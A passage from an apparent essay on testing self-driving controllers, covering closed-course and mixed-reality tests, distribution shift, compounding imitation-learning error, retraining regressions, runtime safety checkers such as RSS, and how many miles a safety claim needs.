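For the licensing test, Liu's team chose 14 scenarios that represent 71.5% of crashes in the urban setting they studied. To build the scenario in which another car cuts in, they extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic and calculated how hard the tested car would have to brake for each combination of gap and relative speed. They discarded cases that needed almost no response and cases harder than any the human drivers had managed, then sampled the riskiest remaining cases most densely. The 14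 scenarios yielded 723 cases. The team ran each case three times, and a car that collided in any run failed the whole test.

They ran the full set in simulation on Autoware, another open-source driving system. They gave it the exact positions of other road users, so the test covered its decisions but not its perception. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios and failed 224 of the 723 cases. It passed all 50 cases with a pedestrian on a marked crossing but failed 26 of the 33 in which the pedestrian crossed elsewhere, so a course where pedestrians used only marked crossings would not have revealed these failures. In one of them, the pedestrian started nearly 15 metres away, which the team considered low risk.

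On the physical track, the team tested the Tesla in ten cases from two scenarios, an oncoming car turning across its path and a child crossing away from a marked crossing. The Tesla passed all ten. The team presented this as a demonstration that outsiders can run such tests, and ten cases could hardly support a broader claim. Peng (2019) had already acknowledged in *Mcity ABC Test*, an earlier proposal from the same site, that the number of tests anyone can run on a track is limited. According to an opinion piece in The Hill, Mcity has since run the licensing test on a range of commercial systems and found several deficiencies in their behaviour.

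The 71.5% figure comes from ordinary crash records, which are a sensible basis for choosing scenarios, but an automated car may crash in different situations than people do. During the simulated laps, Autoware sometimes got stuck in a small roundabout. When another vehicle edged in slightly, Autoware planned a new path around it, and an error then left the car stranded. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular relative positions. Autoware had passed all 40 cases of merging into a roundabout, and a tester working from crash records would have had little reason to test for this fault. Autoware's developers fixed it after Liu's team reported it.

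### Simulated traffic on a real track

Mixed-reality testing aims to add situations to a test track without adding robots or stunt drivers. A real car drives on an empty course while a computer simulates traffic around it. IEEE Spectrum's *Self-Driving Cars Learn About Road Hazards Through Augmented Reality* describes the version that Mcity introduced in 2017. The car broadcasts its position and speed by radio ten times a second. A traffic simulator moves a virtual copy of the car to match, lets the simulated vehicles react to it, and sends their positions back to the real car, which responds as if those vehicles were real. The researchers used this system to send a virtual train across a level crossing and virtual cars through red lights.

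Liu's team later ran the Driving Intelligence Test this way, with Autoware driving a real Lincoln. On one lap the Lincoln had a green light when a simulated car ran the red. The Lincoln braked too late and hit the simulated car, without harming anyone. The brakes, tyres and steering were real, which is an advantage over wholly simulated tests. But the team again gave Autoware the positions of the other vehicles directly, so the cameras and lidar did not have to detect them. The test therefore left out circumstances such as a tree's shadow that confuses the sensors or a manhole cover that looks like a lorry on radar, which engineers call triggering conditions.

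Waabi, which develops self-driving lorries, says it has closed this gap. In *The ultimate driving test for AI*, its founder, Urtasun (2025), describes an onboard simulator that adds virtual pedestrians and vehicles to the lorry's camera and lidar data within a few milliseconds. Simulated children can then run out from behind parked cars and simulated drunk drivers can approach head-on, one after another, with no setup time. Urtasun claims that this removes all the previous constraints of closed-course testing.

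That is a developer's claim, and Urtasun gives no test results to support it, such as the number of scenarios, the failure rate, or a comparison of how the lorry reacts to a virtual pedestrian and to a physical dummy in the same place. The comparison matters most, because a lorry that brakes for rendered children may not brake for real ones. Even if the rendering is perfect, simulated rain does not make the track slippery. The simulator can produce only what comes from its designers or its training data. Mixed reality makes each case much cheaper to run, which helps a great deal with the 3,456 variations on the parked van, but it does not solve the problem of situations nobody thought of.

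### Whether harder cases make up for missing ones

A developer could argue that a course does not have to contain every road situation if it is harder than the road. Most road miles are uneventful, whereas a track can present one emergency after another, so a controller that handles the track can presumably handle ordinary driving.

Passing a hard test is good evidence of passing easier ones when the tests are variations on a single situation and engineers understand what makes it difficult. If a van can stop for a child 24 metres away at 25 miles an hour, its brakes can also stop it at 15. The inference is much less convincing across different situations. Autoware avoided a badly parked vehicle in all 84 cases, many of them presumably awkward, but still failed with the low-risk pedestrian. The Mcity researchers ranked difficulty by how hard a car would have to brake, compared with what human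 drivers do, but a situation can be difficult for software for other reasons.

They also cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Most driving happens in ordinary conditions too, so this figure alone does not show that ordinary conditions are riskier per mile. But it suggests that a course made up entirely of emergencies would miss many of the situations in which crashes happen.

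Hard cases can even produce an estimate of the crash rate, provided that the testers know how much they have exaggerated the danger. In the Driving Intelligence Test, simulated drivers behave dangerously far more often than real ones, and the researchers correct for this by weighting each result:

weight = probability of the events in real traffic ÷ probability of the events in the test

If a sequence of events is 1,000 times as likely in the test as on the road, a crash in it counts as a thousandth of a crash. For Autoware, the estimate came to about one crash every 330 miles, compared with one every 330,000 miles for human drivers in Michigan. The method requires a probability for everything the other drivers do, which the team had to get from a traffic model adjusted to match Michigan's crash records. A scenario an engineer has thought up, like Waymo's person stepping out of a portable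 toilet, has no such probability. Passing it is reassuring, but nobody can say how much it should lower the estimated rate of harm.

Staged emergencies also don't test how well a controller avoids dangerous situations. Fewer cars cut in front of a good driver, who stays out of their blind spots. In a staged cut-in, the other car cuts in no matter how the controller has been driving, so a controller that habitually sits in blind spots faces the same test as one that never does. How often a car meets a dangerous situation depends partly on how it drives, so two controllers with identical track results could have quite different crash rates on the same roads.

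## Why a learned controller may behave differently in untested conditions

Traffic will always produce situations that a test team didn't stage. A closed-course pass is therefore evidence of road safety only if the controller's good behaviour carries over to untested conditions. Engineers often make similar assumptions. If a bridge holds a 20-tonne lorry, they don't test it again with a 15-tonne one, because they understand the forces involved. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a large neural network will respond to an image slightly different from those it was tested on, so engineers need evidence that a learned controller will also behave well in untested conditions.

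### Distribution shift

Training adjusts a network's weights until its average error on the training examples is small. There are good statistical reasons to expect a similarly small error on new examples if they come from the same source in the same proportions. When conditions change, those reasons no longer apply. The controller may still drive well, but its low training error is no longer evidence that it will. The change need not be dramatic. For example, fresh lane paint and foam pedestrians make a closed course different from most streets.

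Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, measured how small changes to a driving situation affect learned driving models. They built 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA situation and the other an altered version, such as an animal crossing the road where a pedestrian had been. Seven learned models succeeded 22.8% less often, on average, on the altered routes. The researchers also extended a hand-written program, which had access to the simulator's exact state, to handle the new situations. Its success rate fell by less than 2%, so the altered routes were drivable.

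The size of the drop depended heavily on what the car had to do. The four strongest models mostly still slowed down for unfamiliar obstacles, and their combined score on those routes fell by only 7.2%. The score fell by 53.6% when the right response was rare in the training data, such as stopping and waiting at a completely blocked road. One model, SimLingo, hit a group of people walking along the lane ahead in 87% of runs, which a tester might not have expected after watching a model brake for a deer.

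CARLA reuses a small stock of objects and situations, so models trained in it may be unusually prone to memorising them. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation for this reason. The pairs still show that a model can score well in familiar conditions and fail completely after one small change to them.

### Right actions from the wrong cues

One reason for such failures is causal confusion, in which a controller learns to respond to something that merely accompanies the real reason for an action. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of camera images that show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the human driver brakes. A network can predict the driver's braking very accurately from the light, but when the network controls the car, it will brake only if the car is already braking.

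Testing the network on new recordings does not reveal the problem, because the light and the braking occur together in those recordings too. de Haan and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in a realistic video-game world, where researchers trained two versions of a driving network. The version that also received the car's recent path was better at predicting human actions on unseen recordings. When the networks drove, however, that version averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the version without the path. A likely explanation is that a car's recent movements are very useful for predicting what its driver will do next but of little help in deciding what the driver should do.

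Fail2Drive reports similar confusions. PlanT 2.0, a model that received the exact position of every object, drove around standard roadworks almost perfectly. When the researchers removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign blocking the way, its score fell from 100 to 0. TransFuser++, which uses cameras and lidar, scored only 33 on a standard roadworks layout, and 0 without the main warning sign. These models had apparently learned to change lanes at a cone or a sign, rather than that a car can't drive through solid objects. In DrivingBench, Sol made a cruder mistake of this type when it steered by the colours of the cones.

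This is a problem for closed-course testing because a course is full of distinctive cues. If a developer also trains on data from the track, a controller could learn to brake for the look of a foam dummy or the flat platform under it, rather than for a person. It would then pass every pedestrian test. Testers can check for this by breaking the link between the cue and the right action, for example by putting an empty platform beside the lane or using a dummy in ordinary clothes without a platform.

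Evidence that vision-language models do better is mixed at best so far, even though their training text includes many explanations of why drivers brake. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested 13 models on questions about causes in driving scenes. The best answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Models that answered more questions correctly did not tend to give better driving responses, as with Grok and Sol in the car park. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) describes reliance on shortcuts as an open problem in end-to-end driving, and warns that a better driving score may reflect shortcuts in the language itself.

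### How small errors build up

A controller's actions also affect the conditions it encounters later. In imitation learning, the controller trains on recordings of competent drivers, who stay near the middle of the lane. If it steers slightly wrong and drifts towards the kerb, it encounters a situation that is rare in those recordings. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from the situations it was trained on. This process is called compounding error.

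A short calculation shows how many errors this can cause. Suppose the controller makes *T* decisions during a drive, and in situations like those in the recordings it chooses wrongly with probability *e*. Assume the worst case, in which every decision after the first wrong one is also wrong.

1. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most *e*.
2. If it comes at step 1, all *T* decisions are wrong. If it comes at step 2, *T* − 1 are wrong, and so on down to a single wrong decision at the last step.
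3. The expected number of wrong decisions is therefore at most *e* × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1), which equals *eT*(*T* + 1)/2, or roughly *eT*²/2.

A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 600 in a one-minute drive, so *T* is 600. If it errs once in 10,000 decisions and recovers at once from every mistake, it would make 0.06 wrong decisions per drive on average, compared with about 18 if it never recovers. Doubling the drive to two minutes doubles the first average to 0.12 but quadruples the second to about 72.

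About 94% of these one-minute drives contain no mistake, so the controller would probably pass a one-minute course. But in an hour of driving, it would have a 97% chance of getting lost at some point.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the general bound as *T*²*e* and note that in some problems the cost does grow with the square of the length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no learning method can avoid this growth in every problem.

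Errors on real roads usually grow less than the calculation predicts, because a car that drifts a little can steer back. Theorists disagree about how much less. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that a different measure of training error can remove the calculation's dependence on task length, at least when the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous actions, such as steering angles, errors can grow exponentially even in systems that seem unlikely to amplify them, though sufficiently varied demonstrations prevent this. Because these results rest on different assumptions, experiments with actual driving models are a better guide.

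*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested driving models on turns at junctions. On a standard benchmark, which asks for a four-second plan from a recorded scene, four leading models produced acceptable plans for 86–95% of turns. The researchers then had these models and two others drive 269 turns in simulators reconstructed from real camera recordings. The six models passed 36% of the turns on average. Most failures did not involve traffic, and the car typically ran off the road or hit something beside it.

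One comparison isolates the effect of the controller's own mistakes. When the researchers placed a model called garage at positions from the human's drive, its plan strayed more than a metre from the human's path in 2–3% of the frames inside junctions. When garage had driven itself to the junction, its plan strayed that far in 12% of the frames.

Small errors in the car's heading were enough to cause failures. The researchers retested three models on turns they had passed, but rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entry to the junction. Rotation in the more harmful direction, which differed between models, made them fail between 18% and 32% of those turns. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways made almost no difference. In one simulator, the researchers started each turn from eight slightly different positions or speeds. Most models had mixed results on between a quarter and two-fifths of the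 turns, passing from some starts and failing from others. A track team that always starts the car from the same position could easily miss these failures.

Ross and colleagues proposed the standard remedy, an algorithm called DAgger. The controller drives, an expert supplies the right action for each situation the controller encounters, and the developers add these examples to the training data and repeat. The training data then includes situations caused by the controller's own mistakes as well as examples of good driving. The extra error then grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*², as long as the expert could recover quickly from any single mistake.

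Gao and colleagues tried this on the lane-keeping network from openpilot, the program that carried out the steering commands in DrivingBench. The network was not designed for junctions and at first passed 19% of the turns in one simulator. Training on human recordings raised this to 51%, and training on situations the network had reached itself raised it to 76%. The pass rate also rose in two other simulators, to 56% and 47%. Replays of the human drivers still did better, passing 88–100%.

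The team then tried to fix the remaining failures by pushing the car off its path near junctions and teaching it to return. The retrained network recovered from 23 of 27 pushes, compared with 14 for a network trained for just as long without new data. It was no better at turns without a push, and in one simulator its pass rate on those turns was 17 percentage points lower.

### What retraining does to earlier tests

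Retraining a network to handle one situation better can make it handle others worse, because the same weights produce its behaviour in every situation. If engineers edit a written rule about roundabouts, a reviewer can look up where else the program uses that rule. Training on roundabouts, however, changes weights that also affect how the car handles pedestrian crossings and motorway exits. The car's earlier behaviour there may be lost unless developers include examples of it in the retraining.

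In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) studied two learned planners, which choose a path based on a list of nearby objects. They retrained each planner on seven groups of recorded situations, one group after another, and compared it with the original version on 56 simulated scenarios. They did this 12 times for one planner, PlanTF, using different retraining methods and group orders. Across those 12 runs, results changed from pass to fail 146 times and from fail to pass only 56 times.

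The average score hid much of the change from retraining. In PlanTF's main runs, a single round of retraining switched the result in 26–29% of the scenarios outside the group the planner was learning, but the overall pass rate moved by no more than about 6 percentage points because gains in some scenarios offset losses in others. Some of this change is due to chance, since two retraining runs that differed only in their random starting numbers could disagree on as many as 13 of the 56 scenarios. Test results from before a planner is retrained may therefore no longer hold afterward.

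The other planner, Diffusion Planner, originally passed 48 of the 56. One retraining method made it lose 28 of those passes and gain two, and nearly all the losses came from training on a single group of recordings labelled "stationary". With a few hundred stored examples from each earlier group mixed in, it lost only one pass and gained two. But on a larger set of scenarios, the final version from every main run still scored below the original.

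These were academic planners with a fixed training procedure, and a company would presumably reject an update that performed so badly. But it would have to run the old tests again to notice the problem. The 3,456 variations on a pedestrian behind a parked van would take 216 working days on a track, far longer than the time between many software updates. A company can rerun most scenarios in simulation and a sample on the track, but it can't carry over the old pass, because that result applies only to the software version that was tested.

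### The J-turn study

The most direct test of carry-over to untested conditions uses the J-turn, in which a car reversing at speed spins 180 degrees and drives off forwards in the same direction. Engineers study this manoeuvre as a possible last resort when braking alone can't prevent a crash.

Azdam, Doma and Arab (2025), in *ManeuverGPT Agentic Control for Safe Autonomous Stunt Maneuvers*, developed a controller for 180-degree stunt turns in the CARLA driving simulator. Language-model agents proposed a schedule of throttle, steering and brake commands, then revised it based on how the simulated car turned. The car turned to within 10 degrees of 180, the team's criterion for success, in 90.11% of trials with a saloon car and 70.57% with a sports coupé.

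Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, started from the 90.11% figure. Development had used dry asphalt and a single starting condition, so they varied six factors that had stayed fixed and ran every combination once in CARLA, for a total of 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 1,152 trials.

| What they varied | Values | Trials accepted |
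|---|---|---|
| Weather, which sets tyre grip | Clear, cloudy, fog, rain | 20.1% in clear and cloudy weather, 4.9% in fog, 22.6% in rain |
| Wait before starting | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 s | None at 0.5 s, 17.0–27.1% at the others |
| Reverse speed at which steering begins | 6, 10, 14, 18 m/s | 15%, 48%, 4%, 1% |
| Angle at which counter-steering begins | 75°, 90°, 105° | Best angle depends on reverse speed |
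| Time of day | Day, night | 16.8%, 17.0% |
| Time the run continues afterwards | 0, 5, 10 s | 16.7–17.2% |

To be accepted, a trial had to meet two criteria. For completion, the car had to turn through 180 degrees, give or take 10, while the controller was active. For recoverability, during the last half-second before the controller handed back control, the car could rotate at no more than 20 degrees a second, and its direction of travel had to stay within 15 degrees of where it was pointing. Of the 1,152 trials, 215 (18.7%) met the completion criterion. In 20 of those, the car was still spinning or sliding at the handover, which left 195 accepted trials (16.9% of the total).

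The most common failure was turning too little. The car turned less than 170 degrees in 666 trials, including 299 in which it turned less than 30 degrees. In another 271 trials it turned more than 190 degrees. The effect of counter-steering later also depended on the reverse speed. It helped at 10 metres per second but prevented the car from completing the turn at 6, so an engineer who adjusted one setting at a time would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

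The 17% figure comes from a grid that gives every combination equal weight, however often it might occur on a road. The grid also varies the speed and angle at which the controller moves from one phase to the next, which are the controller's own settings. A developer would choose good values for these and keep them. The fall from 90% to 17% therefore doesn't measure how much a learned controller's performance would drop on real roads.

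The half-second wait is doubtful too. Chandra Shekar and colleagues think the simulated car was probably still bouncing on its suspension after the simulator had set it down, which has no obvious counterpart on a road. With the best pair of settings, the controller succeeded in 54 of 96 trials, and 24 of the failures had half-second starts. Excluding those, it succeeded in 54 of 72 trials, or 75%, which is still below 90.11% but much closer to it.

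The study shows that success depended on a starting state and on settings that the original test had never varied, so the 90.11% figure did not reflect their effect. It does not show that slippery roads were the problem. Rain had the lowest grip but a slightly higher success rate than clear weather. Fog had a low success rate, but the cars in the fog trials were already moving when the manoeuvre began, so it is unclear whether the fog was responsible.

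The researchers also performed two J-turns with a real Mini Cooper in an open car park. They reversed at about 6 metres per second, a speed at which the simulation predicted that the turn could be completed safely. The car turned 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, both within the tolerance. The angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel peaked at about 88 degrees, close to the 85 in simulation. The car rotated more slowly than in the simulator, which the researchers attribute mostly to the lower speed.

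Peak sideways acceleration averaged 17 metres per second squared in the accepted simulated trials, but the real car reached only 1.6 and 4.9 in its two successful runs. Yet the real car leaned about ten times as far. A car that corners harder should lean more, so the simulator was evidently wrong about how weight moves across the suspension. Two successes in a region chosen for its safety also can't confirm the hundreds of failures the simulator predicted, which would be dangerous to test in a real car.

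### Proving behaviour between the test points

Even 1,152 trials leave gaps, since nobody ran the controller at 8 metres per second or in thin mist. Formal verification is an attempt to close such gaps by proof. A verifier takes a range of possible inputs, rather than one image at a time, and calculates limits that the network's output can't exceed anywhere in that range.

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) applied this to small networks that steer from a camera image. They used two simulated roads in CARLA, a highway and an urban arterial road with tighter corners. For each road, they trained one network in clear conditions only and another in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The proof had three parts.

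1. At many points along the route, they took a clear image and an image of the same view in, say, fog. They defined every blend between the two as clear + *s* × (fog − clear), where *s* runs from 0 to 1. A single number thus describes the strength of the disturbance.
2. The verifier passed this range of images through the network layer by layer, keeping an upper and a lower limit on every value. The true steering output can't lie outside the final limits, although the limits may be wider than necessary. Dividing the range of *s* into 16 pieces kept them reasonably tight.
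3. The researchers averaged the steering deviation along the route and compared it with a tolerance. The car had 67 centimetres to spare on each side of its lane. At 20 miles an hour, they worked out how large a constant steering error would use up that space in 1.85 seconds, a reaction time they had fitted to the highway drives.

The team counted a network as proved for a condition if its average deviation stayed within the tolerance for every possible combination of strengths. They also drove each network in each condition at full strength to check whether the driving results matched the proofs.

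| Road | Trained on | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | Passed, proved | Failed, not proved | Failed, not proved |
| Highway | All four conditions | Passed, proved | Passed, proved | Passed, proved |
| Arterial | Clear only | Failed, not proved | Failed, not proved | Failed, not proved |
| Arterial | All four conditions | Passed, not proved | Passed, not proved | Passed, proved |

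On the highway, the proofs predicted every result, including that the network trained only in clear weather would cope with fog. On the arterial road, the verifier rejected two cases in which the car drove well. It found patterns where the strength of the fog or darkness varied along the road in a way that always pushed the steering in the same direction. These patterns don't occur in the simulated drives, where fog is the same along the whole route, so the verifier's standard was stricter than the driving test and its rejections were not necessarily mistakes.

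In the researchers' tests, the network trained only in clear weather on the arterial road deviated most at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun, reaching 1.01 times the tolerance in fog and 1.87 times in low sun. At full strength, its average deviation was within the tolerance, at 0.69 of it in fog and 0.37 in low sun, so a check at full strength alone would have missed the worst deviations.

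However, the cars left their lanes at full strength, where the calculated deviation was within the tolerance. The intermediate strengths can't explain those failures, so the safety measure seems to leave something out. The team has not yet driven the networks at intermediate strengths, which would be the natural check.

The method has considerable wider limits. The largest of these networks had about 100,000 artificial neurons and controlled only the steering, at constant speed, with no other traffic. A blend of a clear image and a foggy one may not look like thin fog. The images also come from set positions along the route, so the proof only indirectly covers what a car sees after drifting off line, through the fitted reaction time. Ghalan and colleagues present the method as a complement to simulation, which seems right because a proof covers only the conditions that someone has expressed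 mathematically.

### A simpler checker around the controller

Perhaps nobody needs to predict everything the learned controller will do, because developers can put a simpler program between the controller and the brakes to reject dangerous plans. Guan and colleagues describe several such runtime safeguards, including monitors that reject a path leading off the road, rule-based lane keeping as a fallback, and automatic emergency braking. The rules are short enough for engineers to read and check.

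A well-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017. It defines safe distances from other road users and requires a proper response, such as braking, when the car gets too close. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

*d* = *vr* + ½*ar*² + (*v* + *ar*)² ÷ 2*b* − *w*² ÷ 2*B*

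or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the following car and *w* the speed of the car in front. The following car takes a time *r* to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at *a* until then. Afterwards it brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the car in front brakes at up to *B*. The first two terms are the distance that the following car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance that the car in front needs to stop.

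Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles an hour. With a response time of half a second, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the gap is smaller, the checker brakes, whatever the network outputs. As long as the assumptions hold, the following car can't hit the one in front at any pair of speeds, including those that nobody tested.

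But the checker can be wrong if its inputs are wrong. If the car in front is doing 10 metres per second and the perception system reports 20, the formula gives a safe distance of 40 metres instead of 59, and the checker approves a gap that is 19 metres too short. A wet road can cause a similar error. If the tyres manage a braking rate of 3 instead of 4, the safe distance is again about 59 metres.

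The problem is worse if perception misses the obstacle altogether. In Fail2Drive, TransFuser++ drove into large objects that were plainly visible in its lidar data because its detector had not marked them as objects. A safety checker using the same list of objects would have missed them too. Developers can give the checker its own sensors and a simpler detection method, which should help unless the same fog or glare prevents both systems from detecting the obstacle.

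Safeguards also have drawbacks. Guan and colleagues warn that a filter with strict limits can leave a car stuck or make it brake abruptly, which may cause a rear-end crash, while a filter with loose limits adds little protection. They found few formal guarantees for complete end-to-end driving systems, whose safety claims still rest mostly on test scores.

A safeguard can also hide the controller's weaknesses. Guan and colleagues therefore want developers to report what triggers the safeguard, how often it intervenes and how it affects the car's progress. Closed-course results should include the same information, since a pass that depended on the safeguard braking four times is mostly evidence about the safeguard.

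## How many trials a safety claim needs

A clean test record may mean little even if a developer has picked the right situations and has good reason to think the controller will behave the same way elsewhere. A failure that happens once in a thousand attempts will probably not show up in ten. Fatal crashes are far rarer. Human drivers in the US cover about 90 million miles per death, so a test would have to cover an enormous distance to reveal that a car is unacceptably deadly.

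### The zero-failure bound

The simplest calculation covers the best possible result, in which the test cars drive *n* miles and nobody dies. Let *r* be the highest acceptable number of deaths per mile, and suppose the cars' true death rate is exactly *r*.

1. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − *r*.
2. If each mile is independent of the others, the chance of getting through all *n* is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For small *r*, this is almost exactly e^(−*rn*).
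3. This chance falls to 5% when *rn* = ln 20, which is about 3.
4. The cars therefore need about 3/*r* miles without a death.

A car whose rate is above *r* would have less than a 5% chance of such a record, so statisticians say they have 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than *r*. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the car is safe. If 95 out of 100 prototypes were slightly too dangerous, nearly five of them would pass by luck, about as many as the five prototypes that were safe.

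*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied this to the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and arrived at 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. With NHTSA's estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, the distance rises to about 294 million miles, because a lower death rate takes more miles to demonstrate.

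The required distance also depends on the confidence level demanded. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. That would reduce the requirement to about 64 million miles, while 99% would raise it to about 422 million. A distance of 275 million miles is about 3.5 billion trips around the DrivingBench course.

### Estimating a rate and showing an improvement

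A 275-million-mile test that allows no deaths is hard to pass. A car as safe as the average human driver would cause three deaths over that distance, on average, so it would pass only 5% of the time. Even a car ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time. It is more realistic to accept that some deaths will happen and estimate the rate from them, but this takes much longer.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
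|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', after a test with no such events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than human drivers', if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row follows from how much a count varies by chance. If a test produces *x* deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√*x* of the estimate. A margin of 20% therefore requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. At the human fatality rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which the 100 cars would need 400 years to drive.

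The last row is harder because the test has to distinguish two similar rates. If the cars are 20% safer than people, 5 billion miles would give only an even chance of showing it. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the cars are only 5% safer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't establish, before release, that the cars are safe in terms of deaths. Their estimates in years are based on the small fleets of the time. A large commercial fleet covers the distance much faster, but by then the public is already sharing the road with it.

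### A few passes on a short course

Runs of a closed course are easier to analyse, since each one ends in a pass or a failure. Astra passed once in two attempts at the DrivingBench course. If the attempts were independent and each had a chance *p* of passing, the chance of at least one pass would be 1 − (1 − *p*)². This is 2.5% when *p* is 1.3%, which is the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for Astra's pass rate. The same calculation for failures gives an upper limit of 98.7%, so the interval excludes almost no possible pass rates.

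Even this interval assumes too much about the data. The number of attempts was not fixed in advance, because the trial would have ended after one attempt if Astra had passed. Allowing for that moves the upper limit to 97.5%. More seriously, the attempts were not independent, as Ramabadran and colleagues acknowledge. Astra changed its driving after the first attempt, so the two attempts were more like single tests of two different drivers.

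A perfect record is more informative, although it has to be surprisingly long:

| Runs, all passed | Highest failure rate still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The two J-turns in the real Mini Cooper belong in the top row. The Tesla's ten passes at Mcity would belong in the second row if the ten cases had been a random sample of what the car meets on the road.

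A car that completes nearly 3,000 perfect runs on a test track could still have a failure rate of 0.1% in the tested situation. If it meets that situation once every 1,000 miles, that rate means one failure per million miles. Human drivers have about 1.9 reported crashes of all kinds per million miles, so this situation alone could cause about half as many crashes as human drivers have in total.

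### What the bound assumes

The 3/*r* rule assumes that the miles in the test resemble the miles in service. Suppose a fleet completes 275 million miles without a death, but only 2% of them at night. Those 5.5 million night miles are too few to rule out a night-time death rate 50 times the human average. If customers take a fifth of their trips at night, the overall rate could be ten times the human average, despite the clean record.

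Closed-course tests deliberately don't match road conditions, so their pass rate is not an estimate of risk on the road. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, also question how much safety improves when engineers fix the faults that hard cases reveal. In a study of large IBM software systems, over 60% of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many of those could improve safety less than fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

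Another assumption is that the rate stays constant. A car may be more dangerous in rain than in sunshine, but the bound still holds for the average as long as the mix of weather stays the same. Testing only in summer can't support a claim about winter, because the mix of weather changes.

The software also has to stay the same while the miles accumulate, and it rarely does. RAND's 100 cars would cover about 22 million miles a year. If the developer updated the software every month, each version would have fewer than 2 million miles behind it, and driving that far without a death can't rule out a death rate 150 times the human average. Retraining a learned controller can make it fail tests it passed before, as the ContinualDrive experiments showed. The developer therefore needs an argument for counting the earlier miles, even when an update changes so little that discarding them all seems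 excessive.

Finally, the calculation assumes that every mile is an independent trial. A thousand trips down the same street probably reveal less than one trip down each of a thousand streets. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that assuming independence can eventually give the most optimistic answer compatible with what an assessor believes. If the assessor allows for some dependence, a long enough run of successes can even reduce confidence. This is probably because the run starts to suggest that the tests are all alike, so even a poor system could pass them. Confidence can't fall in this way if the assessor starts with some confidence that the system has no faults at all, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), but few people would have that confidence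 in a neural network that drives in city traffic.

### Counting smaller crashes

A test can be shorter if it counts events more common than deaths. In RAND's table, 1.6 million crash-free miles are enough to show that a vehicle matches the human rate of reported crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 reported crashes in an estimated 116 million miles driven by Waymo's fleet, which is enough to keep the margin of error from chance below 8%. At the human fatality rate, the same distance would produce only one or two deaths.

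Estimating deaths from crashes, though, requires assuming that the ratio between them is the same for software as for people. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death. An automated car might have half as many crashes, because it never hits anything while parking, but kill someone in one crash out of 50. Its death rate would be 1.9 per 100 million miles, well above the human 1.09, even though it would look much safer in a comparison of crashes.

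The human crash rates are also uncertain because many drivers don't report minor crashes. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles but an estimated 382 in total. A fleet with 300 crashes over the same distance, all of them reported, would be much worse than human drivers by the reported rate but better by the estimated total.

Records that leave out the type of event can mislead even a careful assessor. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either approves a controller's plan or intervenes. The monitor can mistakenly block a safe plan or approve a dangerous one. They show that if the log doesn't record which mistake occurred, an assessor who tries to use it conservatively can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The same problem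 probably arises with a crash total that counts scraped bumpers and injured pedestrians together.

### Combining miles with earlier evidence

A car normally arrives on public roads with some evidence behind it, such as simulations, track tests and checks of its safety monitor. The zero-failure bound does not include this evidence, but Bayesian methods do. Before the road test, an assessor uses the evidence to judge how probable different death rates are, and then updates those probabilities with the test results.

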